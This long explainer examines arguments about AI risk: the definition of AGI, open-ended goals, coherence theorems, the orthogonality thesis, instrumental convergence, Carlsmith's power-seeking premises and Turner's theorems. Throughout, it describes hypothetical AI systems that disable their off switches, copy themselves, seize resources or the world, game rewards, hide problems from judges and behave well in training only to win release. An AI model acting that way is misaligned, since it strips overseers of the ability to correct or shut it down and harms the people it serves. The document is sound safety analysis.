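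Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that no finite system can be good at everything, but said the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That is too weak a test of generality, because an old desktop computer with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. Kenny Easwaran made the related point at Daily Nous that a universal computer can imitate any other machine, but usually much more slowly, and speed may be part of intelligence.

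However, Hassabis is right about the word. A hospital that treats a wide range of illnesses is a general hospital, even if some diseases are incurable. Similarly, AGI in the ordinary sense requires the range of human abilities, but not every possible ability or a single faculty behind them all. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post about the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. The table supports this. This is a good reason to specify which abilities one means, but we can still ask whether machines have them.

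### Giving up AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more to making AGI the goal of a whole field than to the concept itself. They argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement, encourages bad science, and makes choices about values look like technical ones. They want researchers to pursue multiple, more specific goals and to let a wider range of people help choose them.

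Some recent work on testing supports a similar conclusion. According to CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, the *Science* article *The next Turing tests* proposes replacing the single scale of progress towards human-level AI with questions about particular roles, such as whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit the job. A hospital choosing a program to read scans would learn more from that question than from an AGI score, because a program with no memory of earlier sessions might still read scans well.

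The proposal is less convincing for people who study what broad systems might do. OpenAI and its competitors are trying to build machines that can do nearly everything, and they will probably keep trying whatever academics call the goal. If such machines are dangerous, the danger may come from a combination of abilities that testing each role separately would miss.

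## Does intelligence bring open-ended goals?

An AGI's goals determine whether it would do more than answer questions when asked. A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. If a courier robot's final goal is to deliver a parcel, charging its battery is an instrumental goal. Once the robot has delivered the parcel, it has no further reason to charge.

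People can describe almost anything as having goals, including a thermostat that "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. The description is useful when it predicts what a system will do in new circumstances. For example, anyone can predict that a chess program will try to win, and that it will look for another attack if the first one fails, even though hardly anyone could work out its next move from its code. A rock that rolls downhill and lands on a ledge, by contrast, doesn't look for a way round. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) suggests a similar test for preferences, based on whether something inside the system tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. A system could pass either test without being conscious.

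By this test, the same language model may have goals in one setting and hardly any in another. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a model behaves much more like an agent when it runs inside a harness that carries out its plans.

### Bounded and open-ended goals

A goal can be open-ended in three ways. It may have no limit in quantity, so more is always better. It may have no limit in time, so the work never ends. Or it may have no limit in certainty, so making success slightly more likely is always worthwhile. The table gives the ordinary reading of three instructions.

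| Instruction | Quantity | Time | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make this report | One report | Ends on delivery | A normal check is enough |
| Keep this shop profitable | Any profit will do | No end | A sensible safety margin is enough |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | No limit | No end | No level is enough |

The shop's goal is open-ended only in time, so an agent running it has reason to save for a bad year but little reason to buy every other shop in town. The paperclip instruction is open-ended in every way. It comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very capable machine turns the whole world into paperclips.

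Even "make this report" can become an open-ended goal if the agent maximises its probability of success. Suppose the finished report has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and each further check halves that chance. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent whose only goal is a correct report will keep checking forever. It may also find that guarding the computer against power cuts helps. If the agent instead applies a penalty of 0.1 percentage points to each check, it stops after the third, because a fourth would gain only 0.0625. A rule that 99% is good enough would stop it before the first check. But that rule doesn't guarantee a modest plan, because a drastic plan could also reach 99%.

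In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon discuss the same problem in games. A game of Go ends after a few hours, but a player can nearly always do something more to improve the odds of winning. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing everybody who might interfere. Real Go programs also try to maximise their chance of winning, but they choose only among moves on the board and have no information about the world beyond it. A bounded goal becomes dangerous in this way only if the agent maximises its chance of success, gives no weight to anything else, and can understand and affect the wider world.

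### The coherence argument

One argument that advanced AI will have open-ended goals is the coherence argument. It concerns expected utility maximisers. An expected utility maximiser gives each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. It would prefer a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 (and otherwise nothing) to a certain outcome worth 2, because the gamble has an expected utility of 3. According to the argument, an agent that doesn't choose this way will sometimes give up things it values for nothing. A sufficiently advanced agent would not do that, so it will act as an expected utility maximiser. Many writers on AI risk then infer that it will pursue goals relentlessly.

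The standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Oslo, Oslo to Lisbon, and Lisbon to Rome, and will pay a dollar each time to swap a ticket for a preferred one. Starting with a ticket to Rome, the traveller swaps it for Lisbon, then Oslo, then Rome again, and ends up with the original ticket and three dollars less. The cycle can then repeat. Ranking the cities in a consistent order would prevent this.

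A consistent order is only part of what the argument needs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
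- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when both gambles otherwise give Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that this theorem includes nothing about exploitation. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), written as EJT, he reviews the results that AI safety researchers usually cite and finds none showing that every agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they depend on further assumptions. The most careful ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so the case for expected utility maximisation depends largely on whether a money pump can force an agent to have complete preferences.

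Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being exploited through a series of trades if it knows what offers are coming and plans ahead. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the choice. But for many people the dollar would make no difference, because they have a gap in their preferences. Such a person might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. They can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option they already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against any preference, since they have none between the album and the egg.

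Tarsney is also sceptical that optimisation turns every capable agent into an expected utility maximiser, and cites Thornley and another philosopher, Adam Bales. Exploitable preferences do harm only if somebody can exploit them, and the effort of removing them might be better spent on something else. A company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences like the traveller's even if each director's preferences are consistent, yet successful companies still use majority votes.

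### A utility function for twitching

Another objection is that being an expected utility maximiser doesn't amount to much. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Take any agent, and for each possible history of the world $h$ and action $a$, let

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

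An agent gets the highest possible score at every step if its utility function rewards exactly what it does. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Similarly, the traveller could have wanted to hold those tickets in that order and pay three dollars for the experience.

Thornley describes agents that can't be represented as expected utility maximisers. This is compatible with Shah's argument, which allows utility to depend on every detail of history and infers it from the agent's behaviour. Thornley starts instead with the agent's actual preferences among given options, which may have gaps. If utility can depend on anything, the coherence argument's conclusion is true but predicts nothing. Restricting utility to ordinary outcomes, such as money or paperclips, would make the conclusion informative, but the theorems don't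 establish that version.

Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. In Grace's example, a digital assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they used to get for $5. An outside observer could invent a utility function that all three steps maximise. But if the assistant values the user's money and access to the gym, and weighs them inconsistently, the assistant, its maker and its user all have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Grace expects the corrected assistant to pursue roughly the same things with less waste, and thinks it very unlikely to start preferring that exact sequence of purchases.

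This is a better argument than the supposed theorem, but Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the pressure may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. Consistency is also different from wanting more and more. An agent that wants one good report and dislikes wasting electricity can be consistent. Coherence makes a goal open-ended only when combined with something else, such as a utility function that includes the report but not the cost of further checks.

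### Economic pressure and Drexler's services

Shah disputed only the inference from intelligence to goals, and treated separately the possibility that people will deliberately build goal-directed machines. There is a strong case that they will. Tarsney observes that AI systems able to carry out complex plans alone can replace human labour, which could make them enormously valuable. A shopkeeper would pay something for a program that answers stock questions, but much more for one that runs the shop for a year. Developers are already moving in this direction, with models such as GPT-6 Astra that can work for hours without supervision.

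In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services. Many systems would each do a bounded task with limited time and resources, instead of a single agent pursuing a broad mission. To develop a drug, one service might suggest molecules, another predict their side effects and a third design a trial, while people decide what to do with the results. No service would need the goal of getting the drug approved. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could expand into new kinds of work. It might therefore be as capable as an AGI, if AGI is defined by output, without any part having an open-ended goal.

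Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, includes Drexler's services among the designs worth exploring but accepts that economic efficiency may favour goal-directed systems. If people coordinate the services by approving every step, the work goes only as fast as they do, and a company will be under pressure to automate the approvals if its competitors have. Once a program decides which services to call and keeps trying until the drug is approved, the company has built an agent out of bounded parts. Drexler's proposal shows that broad capability doesn't require a single agent with a broad mission, but it doesn't remove the incentive to build one.

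Still, people can want systems that carry out long tasks without wanting them to have open-ended goals. A bridge takes years to build, but the task ends when the bridge is finished. Most customers want a particular result at a reasonable price, so they have a reason to prefer systems that stop. The most likely exceptions are goals that businesses already pursue without a limit, such as profit or market share. Economic pressure is therefore much stronger evidence that people will build capable agents than that those agents will want unlimited amounts of anything.

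### What training on long tasks might instil

Developers might also give an agent lasting goals by accident. Suppose they use reinforcement learning to train an agent on simulated businesses, and score it on how much money each business has after a year. The training will reinforce saving, persistence and working around obstacles. An agent that wants only to finish the current exercise well could earn a high score, and so could one that wants to accumulate money in any setting. If the two behave identically during training, developers can't tell them apart by their scores. The difference may appear only after the exercise ends, when the second agent still has a reason to continue.

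Simple systems have made errors of this kind, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It pursued keys as if they were valuable in themselves, though they had been useful only for opening chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop as fast as it could and caused deforestation when placed in other environments.

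Thorstad doubts that capable systems will make such errors on a catastrophic scale. The agents in these examples were very simple, but a model trained on text about nearly every subject can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

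This is good evidence that a language model needn't misunderstand an instruction as badly as older stories about AI suggest. It is weaker evidence about what the model would aim at after months of training on long tasks, because a system can describe the right goal and pursue another, as people often do. The effect of such training also depends on how developers score the tasks. If they deduct points for wasted time and money, and reward an agent for stopping when the job is done, they are training it towards bounded goals. So the argument explains how open-ended goals could arise, but only observations of trained systems can show how often they do.

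### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon take the "almost" to exclude only paradoxical cases, such as a goal of being less intelligent. The thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine would see an endless pursuit of paperclips as pointless.

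The main argument for the thesis is that a good method of finding plans works for many goals. If programmers reverse the scoring in a strong chess program, it will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Bostrom adds that humans care about loyalty, reputation and fairness partly because they belong to a social species, and that an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence could exist, and then treating it as a reason to think that one is likely. The thesis doesn't make unlimited goals more probable than limited ones. It equally allows for a superintelligence that wants to produce one report and then stop.

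### Does the risk argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon accept the thesis under one meaning of "intelligence" but deny that it supports the usual argument about AI risk. As they state the argument, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

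Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise requires general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level, including the ability to think about which goals are worth having. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. The second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one already has. The conclusion follows only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, and in that case Müller and Cannon think that one premise is false. If a Go program can work out that it will lose if someone switches it off, it can already reason about more than the game, and they see no reason why it would never ask whether some things matter more than Go.

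Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, but points out that it would need a standard by which to judge the alternatives. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips would judge a switch to preserving ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips. It usually wouldn't, so the machine would keep its goal. One exception would be if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker switched, and promised to maintain $10^{17}$ paperclips if it did. The paperclip maker would then agree to change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

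Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a moral claim from having a reason to act on it. The Go program could work out that killing everyone would cause great suffering and still have no reason to avoid it. The discovery would change its behaviour only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can find them, and knowing them motivates the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they are all true but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal.

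His reply works best for a machine with one clearly defined final goal. Humans have many goals, often vague and in conflict, and Müller and Cannon note that we often reflect on our goals when they conflict. A machine trained on human writing and thousands of tasks may be more like us. It could judge one of its goals by the others, so reflection could change what it pursues even if there are no objective moral truths. The orthogonality thesis would still hold, since it requires only that a single-minded superintelligence is possible, but it would be a poor guide to the machines people actually build.

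Reflection wouldn't necessarily make a machine's goals more limited, either. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that discovered this and acted on it would have a strong reason to convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains.

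## The argument that most goals favour survival and resources

In March 2008, at the first AGI conference, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some of a very capable machine's behaviour is predictable even if intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His reason was that very different goals call for the same means. A courier robot and a chess robot, for example, both need to keep their batteries charged.

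### Omohundro's drives

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls the pursuit of these common means "drives". Omohundro defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he is not claiming that they are inevitable.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play if it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off. It will also try to break into other computers, copy itself and steal resources, because these let it play more chess. Omohundro compares its behaviour to that of "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", but the robot needs no malice or fear of death to act this way.

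The robot also has a reason to improve itself. A better algorithm helps in every later game, so even a small improvement is useful for as long as the robot exists. A mistake that altered its goals would also do lasting damage, so it should study itself and work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything. Omohundro doubted that programmers could prevent self-improvement by locking the robot out of its own code or making it averse to editing that code, because it could build a second machine to run the improved program. This objection applies to banning one method at a time, but not to a robot that wants to stay within its makers' control, since building the second machine would defeat that purpose too.

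### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most people file a tax return because it saves them trouble whatever else they want, but they don't have a drive to do it.

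An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy still has the goal.

This makes keeping the goal even more basic than survival. Like Häggström's paperclip maker, an agent usually serves its present goal best by keeping it. But an agent might make keeping its word a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals, or adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers. People also sometimes change their values on purpose, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to love it.

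Better reasoning leads to better decisions, which gives many agents a reason to improve their own minds. But thinking takes time and energy, and an agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

Resources are useful because good enough technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Bostrom counts better technology as a convergent goal for much the same reason. He argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe, for example by turning extra matter into computers for planning how to run the planet, or into defences around it. With self-replicating space probes, expansion would take so few resources that it might be worthwhile even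 if each gain were very small. This reasoning is strongest for an agent that has no rivals and never considers itself safe enough. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worth the resources it uses if an agent lacks such technology or has equally powerful competitors.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known illustration in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). He imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

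Russell reduced this to a small mathematical model in a 2019 online argument, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off, the expected reward is 0.99 if the robot ignores the button and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button. A difference of 0.01 is enough because nothing else in the model has any value, and a penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button would reverse the choice.

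Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought this supported his side. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without such safeguards, just as they would be to build cars without brakes. He added that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that killing people is a risky way to get coffee, because they retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

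LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and took this as evidence that companies can correct a bad objective. For Russell, it showed that a capable company had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both were right about Facebook, but its system could not resist the correction, whereas the coffee argument is about machines that could foresee a correction and had a reason to prevent it.

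Russell's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what people want. If its goal is to serve human values but it isn't sure what they are, it benefits from leaving its off switch alone, because a person would use the switch to stop it from doing harm.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

The coffee model proves that disabling a person can be the best means to a harmless goal. The usual argument about AI risk needs much more than that. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

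- Goal realisation: certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Showing that something would help an agent achieve a goal (goal realisation) doesn't show that the agent will go after it (goal pursuit), because an agent usually has more than one goal. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

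He does pursue money in other ways, and hopes that his employer will keep paying him every month. This makes the bank an even better example of the difference between pursuing a goal and pursuing it in catastrophic ways. Nearly everybody seeks some money and influence, but far fewer people would seriously harm others to get them, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

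### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions of the whole argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Does it need instrumental convergence? |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand what power would let them do | No |
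| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them | No |
| 3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive to use | Yes |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | Yes |
| 5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Yes, in a strong form |
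| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Only through premise 5 |

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of all six premises being true at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to give a low result, and someone who gave each of the six 60% would also end up just below 5%.

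Premise 4, that systems with many different faulty goals will seek power, depends on convergence. Premise 3 does too, because if power helps with nearly everything, designers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek it. Thorstad holds that premises 5 and 6 both require catastrophic goal pursuit. But Carlsmith's premise 6 takes the disempowerment for granted and concerns only how bad it would be. Premise 5 also refers to power-seeking "in aggregate", so humanity might lose control to thousands of systems that each took a modest amount of power, even if none of them sought total power. Thorstad's bank robbery example is a weaker reply to that version, since many people who would never rob a bank take small advantages when they can.

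Tarsney distinguishes several ways a machine that successfully sought power could be disastrous. The loss of human control might itself be the disaster, the machine might use its power to pursue a terrible final goal, or it might kill or enslave people to secure its position.

Carlsmith's version of the convergence claim covers only systems that are planning towards goals their designers didn't intend. Even for these systems, he treats it as an empirical claim that may have exceptions. For example, an AI in charge of an electricity grid might wrongly send power to only one of two towns during storms, but never consider seizing more computers to do so more efficiently. Training might produce such a system, because developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice. Carlsmith suspects this would be a "delicate dance", since the system would have to understand how power could help and consistently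 leave it out of its plans.

A common objection is that most people are intelligent and make plans, but don't especially want power. Carlsmith replies that this has a lot to do with their circumstances. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

### When power is easy to take

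In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith admits that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". An agent with some incentive to seek power will do so only if that incentive outweighs everything else it cares about. He compares an AI to an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system to steal money. Her decision depends on how much she likes her honest alternative, what she would gain, how she feels about the methods, how likely she is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

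For example, suppose her job is worth 50 to her, a successful theft 100 and a failed one −200, and her dislike of stealing subtracts 30 whether or not she succeeds. With a 90% chance of success, the theft is worth 90 − 20 − 30 = 40, which is less than her job, so she stays honest. If she couldn't fail and had a method that didn't trouble her conscience, the theft would be worth 100 and she would steal, as she would for anything worth more than 50.

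A superintelligence that could easily take over the world by many different routes would have little to fear from failure, and could probably find a route that its scruples didn't rule out. It would then need only a slight preference for being in charge to have reason to take over. This is the best argument that an AI with goals would pursue them in catastrophic ways, and it relies more on overwhelming ability than on extreme ambition.

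This argument fails if the machine objects to the result as well as the methods. An employee who would hate to be rich at her colleagues' expense might value even a successful theft less than not stealing, so no improvement in her hacking would tempt her. Carlsmith notes that time also matters, since an agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code would gain little by first taking over a data centre. He thinks that people may well be able to avoid giving any single AI such an easy path to power, because slightly weaker AIs could help to guard against it. He is less hopeful about cases where those weaker AIs might join in or stop cooperating.

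### How training could go wrong

Whether a system objects to disempowering people depends on the goals that training gives it. Nearly every system will have slightly wrong goals, but these may be harmless, as in Thorstad's example of a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. The argument works only if the faults are much worse. A system might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount would outweigh the harm of disempowering people. For example, if a machine valued every paperclip equally and considered human disempowerment as bad as a trillion paperclips are good, it would still accept disempowerment in exchange for ten trillion paperclips.

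Developers can cause such faults by rewarding the wrong thing, which researchers call reward misspecification. It is hard to measure exactly what we want, so trainers reward something that usually goes with it. Thorstad describes an agent that put a bucket over its head because it was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick and learned to stand it on end. Carlsmith adds a boat that circled endlessly to hit the same targets instead of finishing its race, and a robot hand that looked to the people judging it as if it were grasping an object when it was not.

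These mistakes are easy to fix once somebody notices them, but Carlsmith worries that they will become harder to notice, because people value advanced AI partly for finding solutions nobody expected. A system whose work is too complicated for its judges to follow can earn high marks by hiding problems from them.

A system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests is an example. In another of Carlsmith's examples, trainers reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit has a green arrow beside it. The system might learn to look for exits or for green arrows, and either goal would earn full reward as long as the arrows stayed beside the exits. Such substitute goals can be simpler to learn than the intended one and bring quicker feedback. In an early simulation of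 evolution, creatures that could hide from predators in trees became so attached to the trees that, after reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

Carlsmith also warns that a system which understands its situation may realise that doing well in training leads to release and more influence. It would then have a reason to behave well whether it wanted to help people, make paperclips or collect keys, so its developers would learn less about its goals from its good behaviour in training.

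Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most pessimistic version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Hiscott, 2025) gives their conclusion as a prediction that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. One chapter of the book is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Yascha Mounk, interviewing Soares, described one of their premises as the idea that AI is "grown rather than built". Soares explained that programmers can usually trace a problem in ordinary software to something they wrote. An AI's behaviour comes from numbers that an automatic process adjusted, so there is no faulty line of code to find.

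Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sugar and fat once led our ancestors to eat healthily, but now that we have modern technology, it leads us to eat Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people wanted and what was good for them grew large as their abilities grew. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same to happen as an AI that is helpful today becomes more capable. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, they add that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it may have many other reasons for acting that way.

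The analogy shows that selecting for one result can produce creatures that want another. It is less useful for judging how large the difference would be in AI, because nobody supervised human evolution, whereas developers can test a system in unusual situations, study its inner workings and change the training. Such tests can reveal a problem early, but only if someone thinks of the situation that exposes it. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to give AI the right goals. The review also considers it an open question whether a machine with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

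### Understanding people and caring about what they want

Thorstad doubts that capable systems would make such crude mistakes, and draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. They argued in 2023 that language models have a good grasp of morality and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. An agent built on a language model receives its task in ordinary words and plans by interpreting them. If somebody asks it to stack one brick on another, it can draw on millions of descriptions of people building things to recognise that a brick standing on its end is not a stack. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents are easier to align with human wishes than agents produced by reinforcement learning.

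Carlsmith answers that a capable AI will probably understand what people want, since this helps it do its work, and that the hard part is getting it to pursue those things for their own sake. He imagines developers training sophisticated agents to obtain bananas in a world full of people. The agents might understand good behaviour better than their trainers do, and behave impeccably whenever it earned them bananas, while still caring only about bananas. Bostrom connects this to the philosopher David Hume's view that a belief about what is good cannot move anybody to act without some desire. Bostrom's own argument requires only that an agent could have other desires strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs give it, so it doesn't depend on Hume being right.

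So understanding what people want isn't enough, but it may still help a lot. In an agent built on a language model, the interpretation of the instruction helps produce the plan, whereas the banana agents use their knowledge of human wishes only when it affects how many bananas they get. But today's leading agents are both kinds at once, because developers use reinforcement learning to make language models better at long tasks. If that training rewards a shortcut often enough, a model may take it even when it can predict that its user would object.

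## Mathematical results on power-seeking

The coffee robot shows that one harmless goal can give a machine a reason to disable people. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals, too many to check one at a time, so several researchers have looked for a general proof. Most of their theorems build on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

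### States, actions and rewards

Turner and colleagues model the world as a Markov decision process, which is like a board game for one player. It has a finite number of states, like the squares on the board. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. Each state has a reward, a number the agent collects whenever it is there. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

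A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. If $\gamma$ is very close to 1, almost all that matters is where the agent ends up in the long run. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is that total for an agent that starts in state $s$ with reward function $R$.

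One common philosophical view is that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number by averaging the best achievable total over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

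### A robot with four possible endings

Suppose a robot has to choose between two buttons. The first shuts it down for good. The second lets it into a room, where it picks one of three tasks to do forever. Each of the four endings has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and only the ending's reward counts. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best ending is in the room three times in four. A robot that follows the optimal policy therefore shuts itself down only one time in four.

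The room also has more POWER. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single reward, while the room has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

The theorem doesn't depend on how likely the different rewards are. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. Six of these give the highest reward to shutdown, and the other 18 give it to one of the tasks. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each arrangement counts once, and this is what they mean by optimal for "most" reward functions.

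The proof works by swapping rewards. If an arrangement of rewards favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the first task produces an arrangement that favours the room. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so the arrangements that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour the room. The same reasoning works whenever the futures behind one action include a copy of the futures behind another, once the states are relabelled.

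In a result that applies more widely, Turner and colleagues prove that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to stay forever in any one state if they could stay in others instead. An agent usually cannot leave the shutdown state, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour dodging the ghost, even though they do not resemble the game's real scoring.

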